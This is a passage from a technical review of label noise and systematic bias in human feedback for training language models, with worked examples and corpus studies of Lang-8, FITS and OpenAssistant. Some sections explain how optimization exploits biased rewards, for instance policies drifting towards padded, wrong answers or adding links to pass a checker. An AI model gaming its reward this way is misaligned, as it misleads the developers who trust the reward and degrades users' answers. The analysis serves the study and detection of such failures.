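observed preference − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½).

Flipped labels pull every preference towards 50%. If each label has a probability e = 0.2 of being flipped, a 90% preference appears as 74% and a 60% preference as 56%. The better response stays ahead as long as e is below one half. At one half, every pair looks like a tie, and above that the worse response wins. *ROPO* (2024) proves that DPO trained on such labels learns the shrunken preference. If p is the true preference, the error is 2e·|p − ½|, which is largest for the clearest preferences.

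The smaller margin also takes more labels to detect. For close calls, the number needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 1.6 at 10% flips, 2.8 at 20%, 6 at 30% and 25 at 40%. A developer who knows e can reverse the formula, as *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) and the other corrected losses discussed under remedies do, but this means dividing by 1 − 2e, which is close to zero when e is near 50%.

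### More votes help in one case and hurt in the other

If three annotators each err independently 25% of the time, their majority vote is wrong when at least two of them err. The probability of this is 3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³, or 15.6%. If 60% of a large crowd makes the same mistake on an item, the same formula gives a 64.8% chance that the majority vote of three annotators drawn at random from that crowd is wrong.

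| Votes per item | Majority wrong, each annotator errs 25% of the time | Majority wrong, 60% of the crowd shares the mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% | 60% |
| 3 | 15.6% | 64.8% |
| 5 | 10.4% | 68.3% |
| 25 | 0.3% | 84.6% |

As votes are added, the middle column approaches zero and the last one approaches 100%.

Real datasets contain both kinds of error. Suppose the shared mistake affects 5% of items and the other 95% have only independent errors. Going from one vote per item to 25 cuts the overall error rate from 27% to about 5%. But the fraction of wrong labels caused by the shared mistake rises from 11% to 93%, so nearly all the remaining errors are in the same direction.

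*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) states the condition under which averaging works. For every prompt and pair of responses, the average label must equal the share of the population that prefers the first response. The paper calls this condition the wisdom of the crowd, after Francis Galton's 1907 report on a competition to guess the weight of an ox. The 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. If a thick coat had made the ox look heavier to everybody, the average would have been too high, however many people guessed.

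The condition has to hold for every pair, because errors that cancel across the whole dataset can still all skew in the same direction on one kind of pair. Under this condition, as under a majority vote, a popular misconception doesn't count as an error. Random flips also violate the condition. When the flip rate e is 0.1, they turn a 90% preference into 82%, so the same response still wins, but by a smaller margin.

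### Uneven noise distorts trade-offs

The size of the lead matters because a reward model's scores depend on it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores equals the log-odds of the preference, ln(p/(1 − p)). A true preference of 0.9 gives a gap of 2.20. If 10% of labels are flipped, the observed preference is 0.82 and the gap is 1.52. If 30% are flipped, the observed preference is 0.66 and the gap is also 0.66.

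Even a uniform flip rate shrinks large gaps by a greater proportion than small ones. At 10% flips, the gap for a 60% preference falls from 0.41 to 0.32, about four fifths of its original size, while the gap for a 99% preference falls from 4.60 to 2.11, less than half. No observed gap can exceed 2.20, because 10% of the labels would be flipped even if every careful annotator agreed.

The bigger problem is that annotators make more mistakes on hard topics. Suppose that, in medical answers, a correct dose should raise the reward by 2.20 and a friendly tone should raise it by 1.10, which corresponds to a 75% preference. A curt answer with the right dose should then beat a friendly answer with the wrong one. If annotators flip 30% of their labels when judging doses and 10% when judging tone, the reward model learns 0.66 for the dose and 0.85 for the tone. The friendly answer with the wrong dose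 now scores higher, even though annotators usually favoured the right dose and the friendly tone when they compared each separately.

This example assumes that the reward model learned the values of dose and tone from separate pairs and adds them up. Pairs in which one answer is better on dose and the other on tone would move the scores back towards the true values, if annotators judged those pairs well.

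Hard topics count for less even when there is no trade-off. For example, if a policy with penalty strength β = 1 starts out giving two responses equally often, a true preference of 0.9 leads the ideal policy to give the better response 90% of the time without flips. This falls to 82% with 10% flips and 66% with 30% flips.

### Systematic error becomes part of the reward

Suppose annotators favour long responses without meaning to. If b is the bonus that a response gets for its length, then

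P(annotator picks A over B) = σ( [r(A) + b(A)] − [r(B) + b(B)] ).

This is an ordinary Bradley–Terry model whose reward is r + b. With enough labels, the reward model learns r + b instead of r, and adding more labels makes that estimate more precise without removing b. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes this point about flattery, which it treats as a feature of the preferences themselves rather than a failure to model them.

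Optimization then makes it worse. Suppose that a reference model gives three kinds of answer to a prompt: good ones with a true reward of 2, mediocre ones with 1, and padded, wrong ones with 0. Annotators give the padded answers a bonus of 3. Only 1% of the answers are padded at first. The formula for the ideal policy, π₀(y)·e^(r(y)/β) with r + b in place of r, gives these shares:

| Penalty strength β | Good | Mediocre | Padded | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
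| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 49% | 50% | 1% | 1.51 | 1.48 |
| 1 | 70% | 26% | 4% | 1.78 | 1.66 |
| 0.2 | 25% | 0% | 75% | 2.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.00 | 0.00 |

The learned reward rises with each row of the table, so a developer who watches only that number will think training is going well. The true reward rises at first and then collapses. Random flips at a constant rate would have shrunk the gaps between the three scores but still left good answers with the highest score, so weakening the penalty would have made good answers more common.

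A general rule explains the turn. Let λ = 1/β stand for how hard training pushes. As λ grows, the average of any feature of the responses changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the learned reward, measured over the policy's current responses. With a learned reward of r + b, this gives

rate of change of the average bonus = Var(b) + Cov(b, r),

rate of change of the average true reward = Var(r) + Cov(b, r).

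The variance of the bonus always pushes the policy towards responses that have it. The true reward r falls only if the bonus favours bad responses so strongly that its negative covariance with r outweighs Var(r). In the example, Var(r) is 0.27 before training and the covariance is −0.04, so the true reward rises at first. It falls once padded answers become common enough for the covariance to outweigh Var(r).

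*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives a similar condition. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises it, which way training moves a model depends on the covariance between agreeing with the user and the learned reward, across the model's responses before training. The analysis assumes unlimited preference data and exact optimization. Real training has neither, so the condition predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

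A developer couldn't detect the bonus just by collecting more labels. Real labels record only which response the annotator chose, so more of them can't show whether the crowd is usually right or usually wrong on prompts where feedback may be biased, as with the mirror-image solutions of the Dawid–Skene model. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025), a working paper, analyses feedback that may be biased on a share α of prompts and derives a bound on the resulting loss that shrinks exponentially with the number of labels. But its calculation treats each label as a record of whether the annotator chose the truly better response.

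Gaikwad's other idea, that it helps to know where the bias is, holds up better. If the bias affects 5% of prompts and nobody knows which ones, 19 out of 20 trusted labels will go to prompts that don't need them.

### Yes-or-no rewards and the factor J

Some feedback is a yes or no on a single response, such as a thumbs-up from a user or a pass from an automatic checker. A false positive approves a bad response and a false negative rejects a good one. If the two rates are FP and FN, a good response earns an average reward of 1 − FN and a bad one earns FP. The difference between them is

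J = 1 − FP − FN.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers, gives the average observed reward as FP + J × (true reward). When labels flip at rate e in both directions, J is 1 − 2e, the same factor as before. Common training methods compare several responses to the same prompt and subtract their average reward, which removes the constant FP and leaves the true signal multiplied by J.

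In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed how this affects a whole training run with GRPO, a popular algorithm that also divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. If J is positive, the share of wrong responses falls towards zero. If J is zero, the policy drifts without improving, and if J is negative, wrong responses take over. They conclude that noise with a positive J changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up, and say that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps.

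That rule of thumb underestimates how much noise slows learning late in training. With FP and FN both at 25%, learning runs at half speed when half of the responses are wrong, but at only a third of full speed when 10% are wrong, because noise keeps the standard deviation high. According to Rad and colleagues' formulas, the share of wrong responses eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square of the number of steps if there are no false negatives, but only in inverse proportion to the number of steps if there are some. Cutting that share by a factor of ten therefore takes about 3.2 times as many steps without false negatives and 10 times as many with them. With the same training budget, the noisy run ends with a worse model.

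The analysis assumes that FP and FN depend only on whether the response is good. But some users might approve every good answer and also any answer that contains a link. If 2% of wrong answers contain a link at the start, FP is 0.02 and J is 0.98, which looks excellent. Once the policy puts a link in every answer, FP is 1 and J is 0. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) define random errors as those whose rates stay constant during training, and systematic errors as those whose rates can change as the model learns to trigger or avoid them.

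Egashira and colleagues predict the damage from a trigger's conditional advantage, which is how much better or worse than average the responses containing it truly are. For a fixed bonus, this has the same sign as Cov(b, r). If the trigger is common, a positive value tends to stall progress and a negative value tends to make the model worse. Their training runs, described with the later experiments, illustrate this.

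The overall J can also hide a bad subset of prompts. Suppose FP and FN are both 0.1 on 90% of prompts, but FP is 0.8 and FN is 0.5 on the remaining 10%, where most users believe something false. If good and bad responses are equally common everywhere, the overall J is 0.69, but J on that 10% is −0.3, so training makes the answers there worse. Rad and colleagues derive their equations for one prompt at a time, so the effect of training on each kind of prompt depends on the J for that kind.

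Two more limits apply even when errors are random. If training penalises drift from the reference model, it stops where the penalty balances the push from the reward. Noise weakens that push, so it permanently lowers the final quality. And if the model never produces a correct response, training has nothing to reinforce, whatever J is. Gupta and Joshi add that models differ widely in how much random noise they tolerate, which J alone doesn't predict.

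### Learning from people with the wrong model of their errors

The Bradley–Terry model is a theory of human error, since it assumes that people pick the worse response less often as the gap in quality between the two responses grows. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from what they do, have studied what happens when such a theory is wrong. Their standard model, Boltzmann rationality, extends Bradley–Terry to any number of options. It assumes that a person picks each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value, and a parameter called the temperature sets how noisy the choices are.

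Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved exactly which errors this model tolerates when data is unlimited. The learned reward has the right optimal policies as long as the person's most likely action in every situation is the best one. It ranks all policies correctly only if the temperature is the only thing wrong and is the same in every situation. Random noise that varies between situations meets the first condition but not the second. This fits the medical example, where annotators favoured the better option on each question but the reward model got the trade-off wrong.

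Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model of a person can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. Their proof needs continuous actions and places the person's deviations from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset, which they consider unlikely in practice. Under two milder conditions, the expected squared error in the reward's parameters is at most proportional to the error in the human model. The first is that a single reward fits the data best. The second is that the probability of each action is strongly log-concave in the reward's parameters, which roughly means that the fit has one well-defined peak.

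In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) object to both the conditions and the error measure. A reward function and its opposite, both scaled down to almost zero, have nearly the same parameters but rank every pair of policies in opposite order. When they measured the distance between rewards by how they rank policies, they found that no continuous model of behaviour guarantees a small error, however small the deviation.

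The two results are compatible, as preference pairs illustrate. A bias of 0.1 in log-odds can lower a 90% preference to 89%, which hardly matters, but it can also lower a 52% preference to 49.5%, which reverses the ranking. Reversing a near-tie does little harm by itself, but the harm grows if the policy can find many responses that differ mainly in the biased feature.

Skalse and Abate also found that a slightly wrong assumption about how much people discount the future can produce a badly wrong reward. This problem arises only when actions affect what happens next, so it matters more for learning from how users steer long conversations than for learning from comparisons of two finished answers. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the analysis to other common models of behaviour.

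Simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) suggest that a wrong model of a person's irrational behaviour harms reward inference more than the behaviour itself. A learner that correctly modelled a simulated person as short-sighted could still infer the reward fairly well, but it did much worse when it assumed the person made only random errors.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies another mistake of this kind that can affect learning from corrections, which is being wrong about the options a person considered. If a volunteer fixes a typo in a bad paragraph and moves on, a learner that assumes the volunteer considered every possible rewrite will infer that the rest of the paragraph was fine.

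### A test for telling the errors apart

By definition, the content of a pair doesn't help to predict a random error once the correct label is known, which suggests a test. A developer takes a sample of pairs with trusted labels from outside the crowd, chooses a suspect feature such as length, and compares the crowd's error rate when the better response is longer with the rate when it is shorter. It helps to do this separately for easy and hard topics. The three crowds below all have a noise rate of 20%, if the four groups of pairs are equally large:

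| Crowd | Easy topic, better response longer | Easy topic, better response shorter | Hard topic, better response longer | Hard topic, better response shorter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Uneven | 10% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Biased | 5% | 35% | 5% | 35% |

More votes will correct the first crowd's labels and identify the right winners in the second, but a reward model trained on the second crowd's individual labels will undervalue hard topics. The third crowd favours length, so a policy trained on its labels will learn to write longer responses.

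The third row also gives the size of the length bonus. The log-odds of a correct choice are 2.94 when the better response is longer and 0.62 when it is shorter. If the true gaps are equally large in both groups, annotators add half the difference, 1.16, to the log-odds of choosing the longer response. With 100 trusted pairs in each group, the difference between the two error rates has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a 30-point difference is easy to detect. Detecting a 10-point difference reliably takes about 400 pairs in each group.

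Developers often don't know which feature to suspect, but they can train a small classifier to predict which crowd labels are wrong, given the content and the trusted label. If it beats chance on pairs it hasn't seen, the errors follow a pattern, and a reward model could learn that pattern too. If it doesn't, the errors may be random or the sample too small.

Trusted labels are also useful in training. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) analyses policies trained on many cheap AI labels and a few trusted human ones. One part of its error bound depends on the number of AI labels. The other depends on the number of human labels and is scaled by how often the two sources disagree, so a badly biased AI needs more human labels to correct it.

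The test needs repeating during training, because a feature that is rare in the original responses may become common in the policy's responses. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false positives and false negatives on the policy's outputs at both the start and the end. The error rate may rise because a better policy's responses are harder to tell apart, so a rise doesn't prove there is a systematic error. A rise that occurs only where the suspect feature favours the worse response is more worrying.

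## Corpus studies: corrections written by volunteers

Unlike a vote on two responses, a correction has no single right answer, or even a short list of possible answers. *Mining Revision Log of Language Learning SNS for Automated Japanese Error Correction* (Mizumoto, Komachi and colleagues, 2011) shows two native speakers correcting the same sentence by a learner of Japanese. Both versions are fine, though three people show their feelings "in their own expressions" in one and "in their own way" in the other.

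People who correct a text can also make more kinds of mistakes than people who vote. They can miss an error, introduce a new one, rewrite a sentence that needed no change, or type a comment to the writer into the corrected text.

The Dawid–Skene model can't handle written corrections directly, because its confusion matrices require a set of labels that recur across many items. If every distinct sentence counts as a label, nearly every label occurs only once, and two people who write different good corrections count as disagreeing.

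One way around this is to split each correction into edits, such as changing "go" to "goes", and treat each edit as a yes-or-no question. In *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) did this with a language model instead of a crowd, sampling eight corrections of each sentence and keeping only the edits that appeared in enough of them. On CWEB-G, a test set with few errors, they kept only edits that appeared in all eight samples from Llama 3.1 8B. This raised precision, the share of the model's edits that match the reference corrections, from 19.8% to 37.9%. Recall, the share of the reference edits that the model made, fell from 61.5% to 33.1%. On JFLEG, where the references also make sentences more fluent, the best thresholds were one to three samples out of eight, probably because there are many ways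 to make a sentence more fluent.

Voting on edits counts leaving a word unchanged as a vote against changing it. This suits models that change too much, but it's a poor fit for people, because a volunteer who leaves a word alone may have approved it or may not have noticed it, and the data looks the same either way.

### How Lang-8 collected its corrections

Lang-8 is a website where people post diary entries in a language they are learning and native speakers, who aren't necessarily teachers, correct them. Learners are encouraged to correct other members' writing in return. Mizumoto and colleagues collected 925,588 sentences by learners of Japanese. Volunteers had corrected 763,971 of them, on average 1.69 times each, which is fewer than the three annotators per item that the Dawid–Skene model needs. The researchers also note that earlier corrections may influence later ones, so two volunteers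 who make the same edit don't necessarily provide independent evidence for it.

The site's editor let volunteers strike out words and colour the replacements, but they used the colours somewhat arbitrarily. To recover the corrected sentences, the researchers deleted the struck-out words and kept the rest, including any comments the volunteers had added. One learner wrote, correctly, "I went to a public bath", and the volunteer added that it would be better to say when. A model trained on that pair would learn to append advice. Many other volunteers just added "GOOD". The researchers removed these comments with a few simple rules, which left 849,894 pairs. They then trained a correction system on the pairs and found that none of its mistakes came from comments.

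They had also noticed that volunteers sometimes left errors in place, but thought this rare enough to be "safe to ignore". One of their own examples suggests otherwise, because the reference sentence is missing the same Japanese particle, *ni*, as their system's output.

Extraction can add errors that no volunteer made. Rothe, Mallinson and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Recipe for Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction*, quote a Lang-8 correction that reads "It is It's been cloudy or and rainy recently". The old and new wording appear together, as if the markup for deleted words had been lost. Markup was still a problem in *I play of the cello* (2026), which used Lang-8 to study how learners' constructions differ from native ones. The correction tags were so inconsistent that the researchers had two language models reconstruct the corrected sentences.

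### How noisy the corrections are

In *A Self-Refinement Strategy for Noise Reduction in Grammatical Error Correction*, Mita, Kiyono and colleagues (2020) asked an expert to revise 300 corrected sentences from each of three collections of learners' writing. They measured noise as the number of words the expert inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the number of words in the original correction. Noise was 34.6% in Lang-8, 37.1% in BEA-train, which includes some Lang-8 data, and 42.1% in EFCamDat, which has about two million sentence pairs.

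Mita and colleagues accept that edits for fluency inflate these figures, so the figures don't mean that a third of the words were wrong. In one pair from BEA-train, the expert changed the correction "I will make a poem to kill this pain" to "I will write a poem to get rid of this pain". That is four word edits on nine words, or 44%, although only "make a poem" is clearly unidiomatic. Only one expert edited each sentence, so it is unknown how far a second would have agreed.

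### How missed errors become a rule

Suppose 1,000 learners write "We discuss about our sales target", and each volunteer has the same chance of fixing it, whatever else is in the text. If 60% fix it, a model trained on these pairs learns to give the fixed sentence a probability of about 0.6 and the unchanged one about 0.4. Grammar correctors normally output the most probable sentence, so this model will fix the error every time. If only 40% of volunteers fix it, the model will always leave the error in place.

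The volunteers' omissions are random, but the model's are systematic. More data of the same kind won't help, because it only brings the model's estimate closer to 0.4. The situation is worse when an error has several good corrections:

| Volunteers who leave the error | Who write "discuss" | Who write "talk about" | The model's output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 60% | 0% | "discuss", every time |
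| 60% | 40% | 0% | the error, every time |
| 40% | 30% | 30% | the error, every time |

In the last row, most volunteers fixed the error, but the model never does because the unchanged sentence is still the most common single answer. A model that sampled its output at random would fix this error 60% of the time, but it would also make rare and needless edits.

Merging the edits of several volunteers can raise the share of corrections that fix an error above the threshold. If each volunteer independently fixes the error 40% of the time, the merged correction includes the fix 64% of the time with two volunteers and 78% with three. A majority vote of three would keep the fix only 35% of the time. Merging also collects needless changes, but if each of three volunteers independently makes a particular one 10% of the time, it appears in only 27% of the merged corrections, too few for the model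 to copy. Merging won't help if none of the volunteers know the rule.

Developers can instead set a threshold for how likely a correction must be, relative to leaving the sentence unchanged, before the model makes it. Lichtarge, Alberti and Kumar (2020), in *Data Weighted Training Strategies for Grammatical Error Correction*, tuned a threshold of this kind on separate test sentences. If a correction had to be at least half as likely as no change, for example, the model would fix an error that volunteers fixed 40% of the time, but it would also make any needless change that more than a third of them made.

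Another common practice with older models was to remove pairs in which the volunteer changed nothing, as *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) describes. If "discuss about" is the only error in all 1,000 sentences and 400 volunteers fix it, this leaves 400 pairs, all with the fix. But it keeps pairs in which the volunteer fixed another error and missed this one. It also removes the model's examples of sentences that need no change.

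### Cleaning Lang-8

Three teams tried to clean or reweight Lang-8 in 2020 and 2021. Language models have since overtaken the systems they trained, so the scores matter today mainly for the comparison before and after cleaning. The usual score is F0.5, which combines precision P and recall R but gives precision more weight:

F0.5 = 1.25 · P · R / (0.25 · P + R).

Mita and colleagues trained a corrector on the noisy pairs, then ran it on the volunteers' corrected sentences to catch errors the volunteers had missed. They used the new version of a sentence as the training target if GPT-2, a separate language model, assigned it at least as high a probability as the volunteers' version. They then trained a fresh corrector on the result. The method, which they called self-refinement, assumes that a trained model treats similar sentences more consistently than careless annotators do.

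Lichtarge and colleagues kept every correction but gave some more weight than others. They trained a model on Lang-8, then trained it further on about 60,000 sentences that professionals had corrected. A Lang-8 correction that became more probable after this further training presumably resembled the professionals' work. The researchers ranked all the Lang-8 corrections by the change in log-probability and used the rank as a weight, from nearly 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Partial corrections scored badly, including one in which the volunteer had corrected "applogized" but left "He" capitalized in the middle of the sentence.

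Rothe and colleagues discarded the volunteers' corrections. They trained a large model on professionally corrected text and used it to correct the learners' original sentences again. The resulting dataset, cLang-8, has 2.4 million English pairs, each made up of a learner's sentence from Lang-8 and the model's correction.

| Study and training data | Test set | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
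| Mita and colleagues, Lang-8 only | CoNLL-2014 | not given | not given | 54.9 → 56.5 |
| Mita and colleagues, Lang-8 and two other collections | CoNLL-2014 | 62.8 → 61.7 | 39.2 → 49.4 | 56.1 → 58.8 |
| Lichtarge and colleagues, after training on Lang-8 | BEA-2019 | 62.7 → 68.0 | 52.4 → 57.8 | 60.3 → 65.7 |
| Lichtarge and colleagues, after further training on professional corrections | BEA-2019 | 67.4 → 67.6 | 61.7 → 62.5 | 66.1 → 66.5 |
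| Rothe and colleagues, T5 base model | CoNLL-2014 | not given | not given | 50.5 → 65.1 |
| Rothe and colleagues, T5 base model | BEA-2019 | not given | not given | 59.1 → 69.4 |

In the second row, nearly all of the improvement is in recall. Mita and colleagues conclude that much of the noise consisted of uncorrected errors, which had biased the model towards leaving mistakes alone. This fits the threshold example. When volunteers fixed an error 60% of the time, self-refinement fixes most of the remaining cases, which gives the new model a wide margin. It should do little for an error they fixed 40% of the time, because the first model doesn't fix that error either unless it can generalise from similar ones.

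Self-refinement also adds errors. A reviewer checked 500 replacements in EFCamDat and found that 66.4% were improvements and 7.2% were correct both before and after. The other 26.4% changed the meaning, added unnecessary information, contained errors or read less fluently. For instance, "You need to keep calm" became "You need to be calm". Without the GPT-2 check, F0.5 on the three collections stayed at 56.1 because recall rose but precision fell.

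About one point of Lichtarge and colleagues' 5.4-point gain came from weighting the data used before Lang-8. The gain almost disappeared once both models had trained on the professional corrections. The weights contain information from those corrections, so a developer who already trains on them gains less from weighting. With half the professional data, doubling that data raised F0.5 by 0.9 points, while weighting the noisy data raised it by 0.5. Weighting requires no further annotation, so it may still be cheaper.

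Rothe and colleagues report the largest improvement, but it isn't due to cleaning alone. The model that rewrote the corrections had been trained on professional corrections, and T5 was then trained on its output. A fairer baseline is a T5 model trained on the original Lang-8 and then on the professional corrections. It scored 60.6 on CoNLL-2014 and 67.1 on BEA-2019, which is 4.5 and 2.3 points below the T5 model trained on the regenerated corrections.

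Simply deleting the worst half of Lang-8 helped less, with scores of 58.7 and 60.0. The surviving corrections differed from the learners' sentences by only 1.2% of words, compared with 15.5% in the full corpus. The filter had apparently favoured volunteers who changed almost nothing, and a correction that changes almost nothing may also be one that missed most of the errors. Mita and colleagues had mixed results with filters too. On BEA-train, the smallest of their collections, all three filters they tried lowered F0.5. (Filters for preference pairs, which have no text to repair, come up among the remedies.)

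### From missed errors to needless changes

Current language models have the opposite fault. They catch most errors but also rewrite correct sentences, which is why Goto and colleagues needed to discard so many edits. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* therefore proposes adding unedited pairs to the training data instead of removing them. From the correction of "Alice have a cat" to "Alice has a cat", it makes a second pair with "Alice has a cat" on both sides. The second pair trains the model to leave correct sentences unchanged, but if a volunteer missed an error, it also trains the model to leave that error in.

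Whether a change is needless depends on the task. *Corpora Generation for Grammatical Error Correction* (2019) trained correctors on Wikipedia's edit history, another huge collection of volunteers' corrections. The models learned to make text more concise, for example by replacing "which is RFID for short" with "(RFID)". That edit suits an encyclopedia but is outside a grammar corrector's task. Further training on Lang-8 made the models more conservative, so data that is noisy by professional standards helped offset the effect of data from a different task.

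Researchers also disagree about how to handle multiple corrections of the same sentence. According to *Chinese Grammatical Error Correction* (2025), the Lang-8 training data for a 2018 competition in Chinese grammar correction gives zero, one or more corrections per sentence without marking the individual errors. *Focus Is What You Need For Chinese Grammatical Error Correction* (2022) argues that multiple targets can confuse a model in training and proposes keeping one. In the example where volunteers split between "discuss" and "talk about", keeping one correction would help only if the choice were consistent across sentences. Picking one at random for each sentence would leave each wording's share at 30%.

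### Correcting a chatbot's replies

*Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022) describes FITS, a dataset that researchers at Meta built by asking crowd workers to correct a chatbot while they talked to it. Some workers proposed 1,108 tasks, such as finding child-friendly resorts in the Bahamas, and others asked a chatbot with internet access to help with them. After each reply, the worker said whether it was satisfactory and, if not, explained in their own words what was wrong. The worker also chose one of four options: the chatbot should have searched for something else, it should have paid more attention to the search results, there was some other problem, or the reply was good.

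The next question depended on this choice. Workers who blamed the search wrote a better query, those who blamed how the chatbot used the results selected the relevant passage, and those who reported another problem wrote a better reply. Of the 38,523 chatbot replies in the first round of training data, workers called 52% good, supplied a better query for 13%, pointed to a better passage for 18% and rewrote 17%.

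This design avoids two of Lang-8's problems. Comments have their own field, and the researchers marked them in the training data to keep the model from treating a complaint as a reply. Workers also had to judge every reply, so the researchers never had to treat a missing correction as approval. Xu and colleagues found that feedback about a particular step, such as the search query, improved the chatbot more than feedback about the final reply alone, and that combining this feedback with the yes-or-no judgements worked best.

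A bad correction could affect more than one turn. After a worker rewrote a reply, the conversation continued as if the chatbot had written the new version, so later replies and feedback built on it. Three other workers checked each conversation, and at least two of them judged the task complete in 90.4% of cases. The figure should have been 100% if the workers were perfect, since they could always supply what the chatbot lacked. Because the check covered whole conversations, it doesn't give an error rate for the corrections themselves.

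Few people would answer so many questions without pay. On BlenderBot 3, a later public chatbot from Meta, users could just click like or dislike. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022) imitated this shortage of detailed feedback by keeping the yes-or-no judgements and better replies for only 20% of the FITS training data. It then trained models to recognise bad replies and correct them. This produces many more corrections, but most of them are a model's predictions of what a person would have written.

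### Edits that are right but teach the wrong thing

Users who edit an AI's draft before sending or filing it produce corrections without being asked. They have reason to take care because the text goes out under their name. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) compares three ways of learning from such edits: imitation, preference pairs, and rewarding drafts that users changed less. None is always best, and a combination worked best in the two domains the researchers tested.

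Careful users' edits can also make bad training data. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 clinical notes that an AI product had drafted and clinicians had edited. They estimate that over 45% of the notes contained at least one edit that the model's input didn't support. For example, a doctor might add a recent lab result that the model never saw. The edit is correct and improves the patient's record, but a model trained to produce the edited note from the original input learns to write lab results that aren't in its input.

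The real edits are confidential, so the researchers tested this with simulated ones. Three small language models drafted summaries of hospital stays from the notes of 5,821 real admissions. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the summary a clinician had written at the time. After the small models were trained on the edited drafts, their summaries came closer to the clinicians' summaries. For example, one measure of shared medical terms rose from 0.25 to 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B. But the model's accuracy score, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 3.39 to 1.94. The other two models' accuracy scores also fell, by 0.97 and 0.18 points.

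A developer who compared the model's output only with what clinicians wrote would have seen an improvement. The invented details also don't average out over many users. The more conscientiously clinicians add information the model couldn't know, the more consistently they train it to invent details.

The remedy was to have GPT-5.5 label each edit and undo the unsupported ones before training. This kept much of the improvement with little or no loss of accuracy, even though GPT-5.5 and clinicians agreed on whether the input supported an edit only about 78% of the time. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten admissions. In eight, they found the untrained model's summary better grounded than the summary from the model trained on unfiltered edits. After filtering, the trained model's summary was as good or better in nine.

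The method did worse at distinguishing general improvements from personal taste, such as a preference for bullet points. Its labels matched the experts' on 13 of 25 edits, and the experts were unanimous on only 16. The dataset may also make unsupported content look more common than it is, because it could be missing some of the notes that clinicians relied on.

FITS partly avoids this problem because workers who select a passage from the search results supply evidence with their correction. Those who write a better reply from personal knowledge don't supply any evidence.

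### OpenAssistant: volunteers on both sides

In OpenAssistant, a project to build an open alternative to ChatGPT's training data, volunteers wrote both prompts and replies, instead of correcting a model's replies, and judged each other's work. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that over 13,500 people contributed to 161,443 messages in 35 languages, with 461,292 quality ratings. Writing opening prompts was more popular than writing replies. Most of the 66,497 conversations never got beyond the opening prompt, and only 10,968 were complete.

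A small number of very active volunteers wrote a significant share of the messages, so individual habits average out less well than they would if all the volunteers were equally active. For example, if 10 of 100 volunteers write 60% of the messages and the other 90 write the rest, with equal shares within each group, habits average out only about as well as they would among 26 equally active people (one divided by the sum of the squared shares). English and Spanish dominate the dataset, Spanish partly because well-known figures in the Spanish machine learning community publicised the project. Most respondents to a survey on the project's chat server were men, but only 270 people answered.

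The project relied on volunteers to filter out bad contributions. The system automatically removed messages that several users had marked as spam, and moderators reviewed those marked as hateful, sexual or otherwise inappropriate. Moderators also had a "Trollboard", which ranked users by the complaints and negative votes they had received. These measures are better suited to catching obvious abuse than fluent false answers that other volunteers like. The researchers also concede that some users may have entered text generated by automated tools, despite efforts to stop copying.

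Incentives may have strengthened shared tastes. Volunteers earned points, and many of the points for a reply depended on others ranking it highly later. Someone who wanted to climb the leaderboard had a reason to write what other volunteers would like, even if it wasn't the most accurate answer.

When volunteers ranked the replies to a prompt differently, the project merged their rankings with a variant of Tideman's method. In its standard form, the method compares each pair of replies by majority vote and accepts the results from the largest margin to the smallest, skipping any that would contradict those already accepted. This gives a consistent order even when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But the final rank doesn't show whether the top reply won unanimously or by one vote.

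## Studies of raters: repeated ratings and shared misjudgements

People who only choose between finished responses make mistakes too. Published estimates of how often they prefer the worse response vary widely, partly because the studies compare different groups of people.

### What the agreement figures compare

Bai and colleagues compared crowd workers' choices with those of Anthropic's own researchers and found about 63% agreement. That is low, since two people choosing at random would agree half the time, but the workers weren't necessarily wrong in the other 37% of cases. The project mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, so a worker could disagree with a researcher without making a mistake. Researchers also make mistakes. If both groups were equally accurate and erred independently, the formula used earlier to estimate accuracy from agreement, 2g − 1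 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1), would put each group's accuracy at about 75%, which implies an error rate of about 25% rather than 37%.

Experts sometimes disagree with each other too. In a 2020 OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts, Stiennon and colleagues found that paid labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73%.

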